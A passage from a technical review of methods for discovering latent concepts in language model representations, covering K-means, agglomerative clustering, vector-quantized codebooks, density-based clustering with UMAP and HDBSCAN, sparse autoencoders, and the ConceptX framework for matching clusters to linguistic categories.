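| Semantic | +7.1 | +8.4 | +9.8 |

The team suggest a different reason for the CCG results. CCG categories are built hierarchically, and Leaders ends with a hierarchical step that may suit them. That could explain why Leaders was ahead at layers 10 and 11, but not why it fell behind at layer 12. Comparing the algorithms on the same layers before fine-tuning would help settle the question.

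Dalvi and colleagues wanted to add new words to the clusters they had found in a BERT model without fine-tuning, and first tried assigning each word to the nearest centroid. This was inaccurate, which they attribute to the clusters being "non-spherical and irregularly shaped". K-means assigns every vector to the nearest centroid, so it could not have produced clusters of that shape. However, the shapes may partly come from Ward's method. It never revisits a merge, so a vector can remain in one cluster after another cluster's centroid has become nearer, whereas K-means would move it to the nearer one.

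The alignment score could also favour K-means because it rises when a tag is split into more clusters. An algorithm that cuts nouns into many small clusters gets more aligned clusters than one that keeps them in a few large ones, without finding anything new. On the equal part-of-speech samples, K-means had 12 points more aligned clusters but the same coverage, so it had found more clusters within the same number of tags. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because coverage of the semantic tags rose by 9 points.

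Agglomerative clustering produced more small clusters, so the rule about five different words probably excluded more of its clusters. Hawasly and colleagues don't specify whether the excluded clusters were still counted in the total. If they were, the rule lowered the agglomerative score.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods without using linguistic tags. They removed a concept's direction from the vector a prediction depends on and measured how much the model's confidence changed. On Llama, concepts from hierarchical clustering had a larger effect than those from K-means in all three tasks (0.026 against 0.010, 0.041 against 0.023, and 0.080 against 0.050). The two methods had similar effects on Qwen and RoBERTa. The team also asked three language models to rank explanations by how well they fitted the model's output. The team's own method ranked best in 8 of the 12 combinations of model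 and dataset, hierarchical clustering in 3, and K-means in 1, which was the combination where the judges agreed least.

These results don't isolate the clustering step either, because the team assigned new vectors to clusters differently for each method. For hierarchical clustering, they trained a classifier. For K-means, they chose the centroid with the highest cosine similarity, although K-means had formed the clusters using Euclidean distance. That mismatch could put K-means at a disadvantage in a model whose vectors all point in much the same direction.

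Lower memory use is a strong reason to choose K-means. Quality is a weaker reason, because although K-means clearly recovers tags well from a model trained on those tags, there is little evidence that it finds better concepts in other models.

### The tendency towards clusters of similar size

K-means tends to split large groups and absorb small ones. Suppose that 1,000 points lie evenly along a line of length 1, and another 10 lie close together on the same line, 2 units from the midpoint of the 1,000. Most people would see one large group and one small one. With K = 2, that grouping has a sum of squares of about 83. Cutting the large group in half and adding the 10 distant points to the nearer half reduces it to about 51. K-means with enough restarts would therefore split the large group.

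This matters for language because its categories differ greatly in size. Word frequencies roughly follow *Zipf's law*, meaning that a few words are extremely common and most are rare. Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026), in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, tested the effect on speech. They cut 4.5 hours of English recordings into words, represented each spoken word by an averaged vector from a speech model, and used several algorithms to group the vectors into 8,372 clusters, the number of different words in the recordings. K-means produced clusters of nearly equal size.

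K-means produced fairly pure clusters. On a measure of how alike the sounds within each cluster were, it scored 88 out of 100, and agglomerative clustering scored 91. But K-means scattered the occurrences of a word across many clusters, scoring 26 against 53 on a measure of how well they stayed together. The combined scores were 40 for K-means and 67 for agglomerative clustering. A method that links similar vectors in a graph and then divides the graph scored 68. The combined score of K-means was also lower in Afrikaans (24 against 38) and French (17 against 33).

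These results don't show that Ward's method would have done better, because the agglomerative method in the speech study used *average linkage*, which merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. Slabbert and colleagues note that Ward's criterion, like K-means, favours compact clusters around centroids. Ward's method also takes cluster size into account. At each step it merges the pair with the smallest value of the squared distance between centroids multiplied by a factor that grows with the sizes of the clusters. This factor is 50 for two clusters of 100 vectors, and 0.99 for a single vector and a cluster of 100. At the same distance between centroids, the value for the two large clusters is about fifty times as high, so Ward's method tends to keep large clusters apart and add small ones to their neighbours.

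Ward's method seems to be less affected in practice. When Hawasly and colleagues ran both algorithms on the same data, the median cluster held 319 words with K-means and 275 with agglomerative clustering, though the average size was the same. Agglomerative clustering produced more small clusters and a longer tail of large ones. The difference is modest compared with the one in speech.

It is also unclear how large a latent concept should be. In the speech study the right answer was one cluster per word, but a concept such as "German place names" contains many words, and nobody knows how many tokens it should have. The bias probably matters more when researchers cluster running text. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of written English, so 906,000 tokens would include about 45,000 uses of it, enough to fill 30 clusters of average size when K is 600. The founding studies avoided this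 by excluding or capping common words. Researchers who use K-means to keep all the data should expect it to split the most common words and categories, and shouldn't assume that each piece is a separate concept.

Dalvi and colleagues mention average linkage as a possible alternative to Ward's method, but caution that it makes its own assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in the data. The speech results are a good reason to try it on text. Memory would still limit the sample size, though. Slabbert and colleagues found that neither average linkage nor graph clustering scales well.

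### Choosing the number of clusters

All of these methods need a value for K, and the two standard ways to choose one failed on BERT's vectors. The *elbow method* involves plotting the sum of squares against K and finding the point where adding clusters stops reducing it much. For the five example values, the sum of squares is 257.2 with one cluster, 32.75 with two, 2.5 with three and 0.5 with four, so the curve bends at two or three. Sajjad and colleagues found no such bend for BERT. The curve kept falling as K grew, until many clusters held fewer than five words. Clusters that small match some linguistic category too easily.

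The *silhouette method* compares a vector's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, *b*:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means that the vector clearly belongs in its cluster. In the clusters {0, 1}, {5, 7} and {20}, the point 5 has *a* = 2 and *b* = 4.5, so *s* is about 0.56. The researcher chooses the K with the highest average score. For BERT this K was 10, which is far too few clusters to separate ice-hockey teams from places in Germany.

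The two failures make sense if many concepts are nested, as BERT's decimals are, because then no single number of clusters is correct. A score that increases with the gaps between clusters would tend to be highest for the broadest divisions, while the sum of squares would keep falling as each group split into smaller ones.

Sajjad and colleagues tried values of K from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and chose 1,000 by inspection, acknowledging that it may not be the best value. Dalvi and colleagues also chose 1,000. They wanted to avoid many clusters of more than 1,000 tokens, a sign that K is too low, and many with fewer than five different words, a sign that it is too high. Hawasly and colleagues chose 600, at the lower end of the range this earlier work had found acceptable.

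Sajjad and colleagues repeated their comparison of layers with 600 clusters instead of 1,000 and found largely the same trends. That supports their conclusions about layers, but it doesn't mean the individual concepts stay the same. Hierarchical clustering gets from 1,000 clusters to 600 by making 400 more merges, so one can trace each original cluster to the one that now contains it. K-means has to be run again for a different K, and the new clusters may not be combinations of the old ones.

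A suitable K also depends on the amount of data. The founding study's clusters held 210 tokens on average. Hawasly's team kept K at 600 when they moved to 906,000 tokens, which raised the average to about 1,500. By the founding study's rule of thumb, an average that large is a sign of too few clusters, which might hide fine distinctions.

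## Learned codebooks and density-based clusters

Newer methods include *vector quantization* and density-based clustering. Vector quantization trains a small network to assign each of a model's vectors a code from a fixed list, and it needs little memory. Density-based clustering groups tokens in crowded regions of any shape and leaves the rest unclustered. Like K-means and Ward's method, both have trouble with tokens that have several properties at once.

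### Training a codebook

Yu and colleagues call their method VQLC, short for "vector quantized latent concepts". It leaves the language model unchanged and trains an encoder, a *codebook* of K vectors and a decoder on the vectors from one layer. The encoder here is a small network, unrelated to encoder models such as BERT. A token's vector *h* goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns *h* into an encoded vector *z* of the same size. It adds a linear transformation of *h* to a small nonlinear correction and normalizes the result.
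2. The quantizer finds the codebook vector *e* that is nearest to *z* and puts it in place of *z*.
3. The decoder tries to reconstruct *h* from *e* alone. Its output is *ĥ*.

Training reduces the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + 0.25\,\|z-e\|^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the *commitment* term, keeps encoded vectors close to their codes so that tokens don't repeatedly switch codes during training.

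In step 2, a small change in *z* usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the reconstruction error provides no information about how to improve the encoder. The team use a standard workaround called the straight-through estimator, which passes the decoder's error signal back to the encoder as if step 2 had not happened.

The codes themselves follow a moving average. For each code *j*, VQLC keeps a running count *n*<sub>j</sub> and a running sum *m*<sub>j</sub>. After each batch of tokens, in which *c*<sub>j</sub> encoded vectors with sum *s*<sub>j</sub> went to that code, it updates them:

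$$n_j \leftarrow 0.99\,n_j + 0.01\,c_j, \qquad m_j \leftarrow 0.99\,m_j + 0.01\,s_j, \qquad e_j = \frac{m_j}{n_j}$$

A code that receives about the same number of tokens in every batch moves 1% of the way towards the average of its new tokens each time. For example, a code at 5 whose new tokens average 6 would move to 5.01.

Some codes may end up far from all the data and never receive a token. When a code has gone unused for 100 training steps, VQLC moves it to one of the encoded vectors that currently lie farthest from their own codes, reviving at most two codes per step. VQLC also spreads out the starting codes by choosing each new one as the encoded vector farthest from those already chosen. These measures seem to work. With K set to 400, between 397 and 399 codes ended up with tokens on the Qwen and Gemma models used to compare VQLC with another method.

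After training, all the tokens pass through the encoder once more. Each concept consists of the tokens that share a code, together with the average of their encoded vectors.

VQLC resembles K-means in what it minimizes. The decoder receives only the code, so it can produce only K different outputs. For any grouping of the tokens, the reconstruction error is lowest when each output is the average of the original vectors in its group, and that error is the sum of squares that K-means minimizes. If VQLC finds better concepts than K-means, the improvement must come from the encoder, the commitment term, the starting codes or the way each method assigns new tokens. The encoder's final normalization is one candidate because it makes the encoded vectors similar in length, much as length normalization would.

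### What it costs

Yu and colleagues measured the cost on Qwen's vectors for film reviews, each with 2,048 numbers:

| Method | 10,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 1.9 GB, about 1 minute | 2.5 GB, about 9 minutes |
| K-means | 1.8 GB, about 1 minute | 17.5 GB, about 7 minutes |

Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens and failed beyond 200,000. Its memory figures are for ordinary memory, while those in the table are for graphics processor (GPU) memory, but the difference in memory use is far too large for this to matter.

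The advantage over K-means is less clear. K-means was slightly faster, and the 17.5 GB it needed fits on a single modern GPU. If its memory use kept growing at the same rate, 5 million tokens would need about 160 GB, and VQLC would be much more practical. However, VQLC saves memory by reading its data in small batches, and K-means can do that too. The 500,000 vectors take only about 4 GB, so much of the gap in memory use may come from the K-means software the team used.

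VQLC also doesn't remove the need to choose K. The team took K = 400 from earlier work with hierarchical clustering, and that value did better than 200 or 800 on the one model and dataset where they compared all three.

### A codebook across two layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, builds a codebook from two layers at once because analyzing them separately would find many of the same concepts twice. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind all these models, adds its output to a running vector, called the *residual stream*, instead of replacing it. Much of what the vector holds at layer 8 is therefore still there at layer 12.

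The cross-layer method assigns a code to each vector from a lower layer and trains the decoder to reconstruct the corresponding vector from a higher layer. The layers are 8 and 12 for BERT and RoBERTa, 28 and 32 for Llama, and 32 and 36 for Qwen. A code is therefore useful if it helps predict the vectors four layers later. Two tokens with similar vectors at the lower layer can get different codes if their vectors differ at the higher layer, provided that the encoder can distinguish the lower-layer vectors.

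The encoder mixes the original vector *x* with a transformed version of it:

$$z = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wx+b)$$

LN is the same kind of normalization as in VQLC. The network learns α, but the team cap it at 0.5 so that *z* stays close to the original. The team used *perplexity* to measure how many codes were effectively in use; it equals the number of codes if all are equally common. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the cap raised perplexity from 63 to 211.

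During training, the quantizer also picks at random among the five nearest codes, with nearer ones more likely, to keep more codes in use. This made little difference, since always taking the nearest code gave almost the same perplexity (207).

Besides the codes, the decoder also receives the lower layer's encoded vectors from before quantization. These are meant to supply routine detail, much of it carried over from the lower layer, so that the codes can represent more distinctive concepts. But the decoder could then reconstruct the higher layer well even if the codes held very little information, so a low reconstruction error no longer shows that the codes are informative.

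The team checked this by training versions without the extra source. The codebook vectors became more alike in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on toxic comments, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.31 to 0.67. By this measure, the extra source seems to help keep the codes distinct.

The resulting codes can separate uses of the same word. In a RoBERTa model trained to classify film reviews, "entertainment" in a negative review went to a code where 91% of the tokens came from negative reviews, while in a positive review it went to a code where 97% came from positive ones. In news articles, "Sydney" had one code in a story about Olympic gymnasts and a different code in a story about a mining supplier.

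The training partly rewards these distinctions. Layer 12 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa feeds the classifier, so its vectors differ strongly between positive and negative reviews, and codes that predict those vectors will also differ. Words also split this way in Llama and Qwen, which the team did not fine-tune, but the difference between classes was generally smaller. The team did not run this analysis on single-layer codebooks, so it is unclear how much the second layer contributes.

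A disadvantage is that every pair of layers needs its own trained network, and the best pair varies between models. Raising K also brings diminishing returns. Tripling K from 400 to 1,200 codes raised perplexity by only a third.

### Looking for dense regions

K-means, VQLC and the cross-layer codebook all assign each token to the nearest of K points. If a model's vectors for the twelve months lay in a ring, the centre of the ring would be a poor summary of those vectors, and K-means might cut the ring into arcs. Density-based clustering can keep the ring as one cluster, because it only requires a cluster's members to be connected by an unbroken path of closely spaced points.

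*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method for image models, and Specht and colleagues later applied it to language models. The method defines a concept as a *manifold*, a low-dimensional and possibly curved shape inside the larger space. It has two stages because density is very hard to estimate in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The first stage is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which reduces each vector to 50 numbers. It links each vector to its 30 nearest neighbours and then arranges the vectors in the smaller space so that linked ones stay close together. Vielhaben and colleagues chose 50 because the second stage could not practically handle more.

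The second stage is HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds groups of different densities. It starts from the *core distance* of each point, the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, which is small in a crowded region. It then replaces the distance *d* between two points with their *mutual reachability distance*:

$$d_{\text{mr}}(a,b)=\max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

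Two points 0.3 apart in a crowded region, with core distances of 0.1 and 0.2, stay 0.3 apart. Two points 0.3 apart in a sparse region, with core distances of 0.8 and 0.9, become 0.9 apart. This prevents a few stray points from linking two clusters.

HDBSCAN next links the points into a tree and gradually lowers the maximum distance at which it counts two points as connected. As this distance falls, clusters split or lose their outlying points. Specht's team ignore any piece with fewer than 50 tokens. They take the smallest clusters, at the ends of the branches, as the concepts and treat all other tokens as noise.

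The analyst doesn't choose the number of clusters, though the minimum cluster size strongly affects it. Specht's team found 9,398 clusters across the 32 layers of Llama and 11,496 across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, about 300 per layer in each model. That is somewhat fewer than the 400 to 1,000 that researchers using other methods have chosen.

### Soft memberships

The method also gives each token a score for every cluster. Vielhaben and colleagues describe the calculation. HDBSCAN picks the densest points of each cluster as *exemplars*, because one centroid can't represent an irregular shape. It combines the token's closeness to the nearest exemplar with a density score, which is 0 if the token would join the cluster only at the density where the cluster first appears and 1 if it would join at the cluster's densest point. Here is a made-up token near two clusters:

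| Step | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to exemplars, as a share | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Density score | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| √closeness × density score² | 0.217 | 0.080 |
| Scaled to add up to 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Multiplied by the chance of belonging to any cluster (0.8) | 0.58 | 0.22 |

The chance in the last row comes from comparing the density at which the token would join its nearest cluster with that cluster's highest density. The remaining 0.20 is the estimated chance that the token is noise.

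### What it means that most tokens are noise

*Token coverage* is the share of tokens that HDBSCAN places in a cluster. The median in Specht's study was 0.45, so more than half the tokens usually belonged to no concept. Coverage is lower for image models, at around 0.2. K-means and VQLC have a coverage of 1 by design because they put the tokens that HDBSCAN would reject into the nearest cluster. Their higher coverage is therefore not evidence that they find more real groups, and the added tokens can make clusters harder to interpret.

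Even if coverage is low, the model may have learned something about the unclustered tokens. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that some regions look like noise because the sample contains too few points from them. If a cluster needs at least 50 tokens and the sample has 100,000, a concept that occurs in fewer than one token in 2,000 can't form a cluster. Specht's team say that HDBSCAN's computational demands limited their sample, but Vielhaben's team clustered about 316,000 vectors on a GPU, so a larger test seems feasible. If coverage rose steadily as the sample grew, sparse sampling would be a good explanation for much of the noise.

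Coverage also depends on the settings. Vielhaben's team set *k*, the neighbour used for the core distance, to 20. They kept it low because a higher value makes the algorithm label more points as noise. Specht's team used 50. Taking only the smallest clusters also reduces coverage, because a token can belong to a broad group, such as place names, without belonging to any of the denser groups inside it. Both choices are reasonable, but the 0.45 figure depends on them and doesn't measure the share of tokens that have concepts.

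Some tokens may have no natural cluster, no matter how large the sample is. If a property varies gradually, as the number of deaths does in BERT's vectors for "die", there may be no gap between one group and the next.

Specht and colleagues think that coverage falls in later layers because the richer representations there are harder to capture. Early clusters may also be easy to find because they consist of repeated words. In early layers, the representations of the many copies of "the" in the sample are still similar because context has had little effect on them. Counting the different words in each cluster would help to separate these explanations.

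### How UMAP may distort the clusters

HDBSCAN clusters the points after UMAP has rearranged them, so some of the clusters could come from UMAP and not from the language model. UMAP's documentation calls clustering its output "somewhat controversial" and warns that UMAP doesn't fully preserve density, which HDBSCAN relies on, and can create "false tears" that split one group into several. UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* still permit clustering ("yes, with care"), recommend HDBSCAN or something similar, and advise against K-means because the clusters in UMAP's output aren't necessarily round.

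Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2023) are more positive about UMAP in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*. They ran it before DBSCAN, an older density-based algorithm, on artificial and real datasets, and found that it made clusters considerably easier to detect. The two views are compatible, because UMAP pulls connected points together. This helps in finding separate groups, but the result doesn't reliably show how dense those groups were originally or how finely they divide.

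Specht and colleagues checked the distortion by comparing distances before and after UMAP for 20,000 random pairs of tokens. They divided the typical error by the average original distance and got 10 to 12 in early layers and 3 to 4 in later ones. These large figures are weak evidence of distortion because UMAP's output has its own scale. If UMAP preserved every shape but made all distances 11 times as long, the error would still be at least 10. Measuring how many of a token's nearest neighbours stay the same would be more informative.

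Another check is to repeat the analysis with a different random start. Vielhaben's team did this for image models, and in late layers the agreement between the two runs was usually about 0.84, where 1 means identical. Specht's team used a single random start for UMAP. Until someone repeats the test on language models, clusters that reappear in neighbouring layers are safer to trust than a cluster found only once.

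### One cluster for many properties

The main objection to clustering is that a token has many properties, but a *hard* clustering puts it in exactly one group. In "Merkel resigned", for example, "Merkel" is a surname, the name of a German politician and the subject of the verb. Putting it in a cluster of German politicians would leave out its grammatical role.

A clustering can record several properties at once only if it has a separate cluster for each combination of them. Ten independent yes/no properties have 1,024 combinations, so a codebook with 400 entries could not represent them all, and would tend to record the properties that affect the distances most and mix the rest together. A tree of clusters helps when one property is a special case of another, as with decimals and percentages, but not when properties cut across each other, as tense and topic do. So the lack of a cluster for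 a property is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it.

*Sparse autoencoders* avoid this problem. They also learn to reconstruct a model's vectors, but as a sum of *features*:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each *d*<sub>i</sub> is a fixed direction, and *f*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of that feature for the token. Training pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active for each token. "Merkel" could have one feature for politicians, another for Germany and a third for grammatical subjects. Ten properties would need about ten features instead of 1,024 clusters. The cross-layer team trained an autoencoder on BERT for comparison, and it had 24,576 possible features.

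Yu and colleagues passed Qwen's vectors for news articles through an existing sparse autoencoder and grouped the tokens by their strongest feature, which gave 1,834 groups. Grouping them by the combination of their five strongest features gave 176,251.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a theoretical reason to expect many concepts per token. They treat a concept as a hidden variable, such as tense or sentiment, that influences which words people write. Under certain conditions, a model that predicts the next token well has representations of roughly this form:

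$$h \approx A\,\boldsymbol{\ell} + b$$

Here **ℓ** lists the log probability of each value of each concept, given the text so far, and *A* is a matrix that mixes them. Every concept then contributes to every vector, and assigning a vector to one cluster discards most of them. However, the result requires that the text almost completely determines its concepts, which seems doubtful for short or ambiguous passages. It also assumes that text comes from a set of separate concepts, so it can't show that this is true.

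The cross-layer team point out that a sparse autoencoder can split one concept across many features, so the analyst has to decide which features belong together. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody has established how the features relate to human concepts, or what test a feature must pass to count as a concept. That criticism applies equally to clusters, but clusters have the practical advantage of a definite list of members that a person can read.

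### How well the replies work

Soft memberships address only part of the objection. They help with a token on the border between two clusters, because the scores represent uncertainty about which single cluster is right. But a token's scores can't add up to more than 1, so "Merkel" can't belong fully to both German politicians and grammatical subjects.

A label can also name several properties, as with Dalvi and colleagues' cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of a sentence. Specht's team had a language model classify each cluster as syntactic, semantic or mixed, and it classified 9% of Llama's clusters and 7% of Qwen's as mixed. Labels that name several properties describe individual clusters better, but each property is then spread across clusters. To find everything a model represents as German, one would have to search all the clusters for politicians, footballers and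 towns, and some German words might be in clusters with no such label. Sparse autoencoders are a more natural tool for listing the separate properties a model encodes, while clusters are better suited to showing which combinations of properties dominate the representation space.

The strongest argument for density-based clusters is that some concepts may not be straight directions. A sparse autoencoder would need several features to cover a ring of months, and the analyst would have to notice that they belong together. A density-based cluster could contain the whole ring. Specht and colleagues found a cluster labelled "Month names" in a model built on Llama, but the label doesn't show the cluster's shape, and taking only the smallest clusters could just as easily have split a ring into separate months. To show that the extra flexibility matters, researchers would need to measure the shapes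 of such clusters in the model's original space, before UMAP changes them.

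## Matching clusters to linguistic categories

A single model with 1,000 clusters in each of its 12 layers has 12,000 clusters, far more than people can read. Sajjad and colleagues had seven such models, so they built *ConceptX*, a framework that automatically compares clusters with existing linguistic categories. The code they released, *Analyzing Latent Concept in Pre-trained Transformer Models*, clusters the words' vectors, labels the words in the text with their categories, and checks how many members of each cluster share a label. If at least 90% do, the cluster *aligns* with that category.

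### The categories

ConceptX takes its categories from several schemes, nearly all of which Dalvi and colleagues had already used on BERT. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer they found to align with each scheme.

| Scheme | What it labels | Aligned clusters in BERT's last layer |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams | strings of letters that words share, such as "ace" | 20 |
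| Suffixes | word endings, such as "-ed" | 5 |
| Casing | title case or upper case | 229 |
| Position | first word of a sentence | 35 |
| Parts of speech | 48 tags, such as JJ (adjective) and VBD (past-tense verb) | 297 |
| Semantic tags | 73 kinds of meaning, such as person, colour or day of the week | 96 |
| Chunks | 22 tags for the type of phrase a word is in and whether it begins the phrase | 63 |
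| CCG supertags | 1,272 categories for how a word combines with its neighbours | 87 |
| WordNet | broad senses from a lexical database, such as artifacts or verbs of thinking | 39 |
| LIWC | themes from psychology, such as religion or cause | 15 |

Both teams also tried prefixes and the last word of a sentence. In ConceptX, prefixes and both sentence positions each accounted for less than 1% of clusters.

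A program can extract spelling and position directly from the text. For parts of speech, semantic tags, chunks and CCG, Dalvi's team trained a BERT-based tagger on sentences that people had annotated, then ran it on the news text. These tags depend on context, so "record" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. For WordNet and LIWC, the team looked words up in a list, so "bark" gets the same labels in a sentence about a dog and one about a tree.

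A cluster can align with several categories. For example, a cluster of German towns could match title case, proper nouns and geopolitical entities. Alignment therefore identifies a property that the members share, but that property may not be why the model groups them together. When Sajjad and colleagues examined the clusters that aligned with casing, more than 98% consisted of named entities. The model had probably grouped those words by meaning, and the clusters aligned with casing because names start with a capital letter.

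### The formula and a misprint

For a cluster *C* and a category *H*, the condition for alignment is

$$\frac{|C\cap H|}{|C|}\ \ge\ \theta$$

where |*C* ∩ *H*| is the number of members of the cluster that belong to the category, |*C*| is the size of the cluster, and θ is 0.9. A cluster of 20 words that includes 18 adjectives scores 18/20 = 0.9 and just passes.

The formula printed in the ConceptX paper divides by the size of the category instead. If the text contains 2,500 different adjectives, the same cluster scores 18/2,500, or about 0.007. Even a cluster of twenty adjectives and nothing else would fail, because it would need to contain 90% of all the adjectives in the text. ConceptX clusters hold 250 vectors on average, so an average-sized cluster could never align with a category of more than 277 words. The printed formula also passes clusters that it shouldn't. One part-of-speech tag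 applies only to "there" in phrases such as "there is". Any cluster containing this word would align with the tag, even if its other members had nothing in common.

Sajjad and colleagues cannot have meant the formula as printed. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that a cluster of "good" and "great" would match "adjective" because more than 90% of the words in the cluster are adjectives. Dalvi and colleagues describe the rule as a share of the cluster's tokens, and Hawasly and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both print the formula with the cluster's size in the denominator. The misprint appears in both the preprint and the published conference version, and the paper's ACL Anthology entry shows no correction. It is almost certainly an error of notation only, since match rates as high as those reported would hardly be possible under the printed formula. Anyone reimplementing ConceptX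 from the paper would need to use the cluster's size as the denominator.

### Counting words or occurrences

The definition leaves a second question open, because a cluster usually contains several occurrences of the same word. Sajjad and colleagues define clusters and categories as sets of different words, while Dalvi and colleagues count tokens, which are separate occurrences. The choice can change the result:

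- A cluster has nine adjectives that occur twice each and one noun that occurs ten times. Adjectives make up 90% of its words but only 64% of its occurrences.
- Another has five adjectives that occur ten times each and five nouns that occur once each. Adjectives make up 50% of its words but 91% of its occurrences.

Counting different words also discards context. If the text uses "record", "call" and "run" both as nouns and as verbs, all three belong to both categories, and a cluster of their uses as verbs would also align with nouns. The ConceptX team emphasize that their part-of-speech tags depend on context, so they may have compared occurrences instead. Hawasly and colleagues largely avoid both problems by counting occurrences and also requiring a minimum number of different words.

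### How many clusters match

The overall columns below give the percentage of clusters that align with at least one category from any scheme, averaged over the layers. The fine columns use the original tags. For the coarse columns, Sajjad and colleagues merged the 48 part-of-speech tags into 27 and the 73 semantic tags into 15.

| Model | Overall, fine | Overall, coarse | Parts of speech, fine | Parts of speech, coarse | Semantic tags, fine | Semantic tags, coarse |
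|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6 | 55.3 | 17 | 39 | 10 | 18 |
| BERT-cased | 47.2 | 61.5 | 13 | 42 | 7 | 15 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 62.9 | 18 | 43 | 10 | 20 |
| BERT-uncased | 50.4 | 63.6 | 16 | 43 | 9 | 18 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 64.0 | 17 | 42 | 9 | 17 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 77.7 | 26 | 53 | 16 | 26 |
| XLM-R | 72.4 | 81.0 | 24 | 47 | 11 | 21 |

BERT-uncased reads text in lower case only, ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, and XLM-R is short for XLM-RoBERTa.

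For most of the models, about half the clusters match a category that linguists or psychologists had already named. The match rate is a poor guide to how good a model is, since XLNet has the lowest rate but outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks.

Merging tags raised the overall rate by 9 to 14 points and roughly doubled or tripled the rate for parts of speech. The original scheme has six tags for verbs, so a cluster with "walk", "walked" and "walking" matches none of them but matches the merged verb category. Dalvi's team saw a similar rise in BERT's last layer, from 30% to 50%, after merging the tags into nine broad classes. Both teams conclude that the models often group words by the broader class. This is reasonable, though some increase was inevitable because every cluster that matches a fine tag also matches the coarse tag that contains it, and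 larger categories are easier to match by chance.

The two studies give different figures for the same BERT model. Dalvi and colleagues found that 30% of clusters aligned with a part of speech and 23% with casing, while Sajjad and colleagues report 13% for parts of speech and no more than 11% for casing in any model. One reason is that Dalvi's figures are for the last layer and Sajjad's are averages over all layers. The choice of words probably matters too. Dalvi's team clustered rare words, and Sajjad's team note that a sample of words seen 2 to 10 times contains many proper nouns. Names share a part-of-speech tag and a capital letter, so such a sample will produce more matches with both categories. It should also produce fewer matches with WordNet and LIWC, which are mostly lists of ordinary words. In Dalvi's results, 3.9% of clusters matched WordNet and 1.5% matched LIWC, while Sajjad's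 averages range from 11% to 21% for WordNet and from 5% to 16% for LIWC.

### Why the multilingual models score highest

Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on many languages causes a model to learn more linguistic properties. XLM-R is weak evidence for this. Its overall match rate is 22 points above that of RoBERTa, its closest English-only relative, but its lead is only 6 points for parts of speech and 1 point for semantic tags. Most of the difference must come from another scheme, probably n-grams, since up to 48% of a model's clusters matched an n-gram. The n-gram scheme includes suffixes, and the share of clusters that matched a suffix ranged from 1% in BERT-cased to 25% in XLM-R.

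The team attributes these matches to the multilingual tokenizers, which split words into smaller pieces, so more words share a piece. On the same text, multilingual BERT produced 13% more pieces than BERT-cased. If n-grams and suffixes were excluded, XLM-R might have little or no lead over the other models. We can't tell from the published rates, because a cluster that matches an n-gram may also match another category.

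Multilingual BERT is stronger evidence for the team's view, since its match rates for parts of speech and semantic tags are about double those of BERT-cased. But word pieces could also explain some of this difference. English endings often indicate a fine part-of-speech tag. For example, "-ing" goes with one verb tag and "-ed" with two others, so a cluster of words that share the piece "ing" would tend to match a verb tag as well as a suffix. Multilingual BERT matches 26% of the fine tags against 13% for BERT-cased. Its relative lead shrinks with the coarse tags, which ignore endings, to 53% against 42%, as one would expect if shared endings had produced part of the original difference.

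The researchers also speculate that a harder training task makes a model learn more grammar. BERT-uncased is trained without capital letters, and its clusters match grammatical categories slightly more often than those of BERT-cased. However, the models also differ in vocabulary and training text, and the researchers acknowledge that separating these factors would take more controlled experiments.

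### Category coverage

A high match rate doesn't mean that the clusters represent many categories. If all 1,000 clusters consisted of singular nouns, the rate for parts of speech would be 100%, though the clusters would have recovered only one of 48 tags. Hawasly and colleagues therefore added category coverage, the share of categories with at least one aligned cluster, and averaged it with the match rate:

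$$\lambda_\theta=\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\text{aligned clusters}}{\text{all clusters}}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\text{covered categories}}{\text{all categories}}$$

The score is the average of alignment and coverage, so it doesn't show which of them is lower. Llama-2-7B scored 0.41 at layer 20, where coverage was about twice as high as alignment. A model with the two percentages reversed would get the same score, but its clusters would be purer and represent fewer parts of speech.

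Coverage is also limited when a scheme has more categories than there are clusters. With θ above 0.5, a cluster can align with only one category of a scheme that gives each occurrence a single tag. Hawasly's team used 600 clusters, so they could cover at most 47% of the 1,272 CCG categories. They attributed K-means' low coverage (25.9%) to the intricacy of the categories, but part of the shortfall comes from having fewer clusters than categories.

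Alignment and coverage can differ widely in code models. Sharma and colleagues compared 350 clusters from CodeBERT, a BERT-style model of code, with syntactic labels from the parser Tree-sitter. At the 90% threshold, 328 clusters (94%) aligned, but they covered only half of the tags. Changing the threshold made little difference, with 332 clusters aligned at 85% and 314 at 95%. After the team fine-tuned CodeBERT to recognise programming languages, 295 clusters still aligned at 90%, but they matched only 21 different tags, down from 36. Coverage fell from 50% to 12.7%, but those percentages aren't comparable because the second experiment drew its tags from six programming languages and so had many more to cover.

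### Matches by chance

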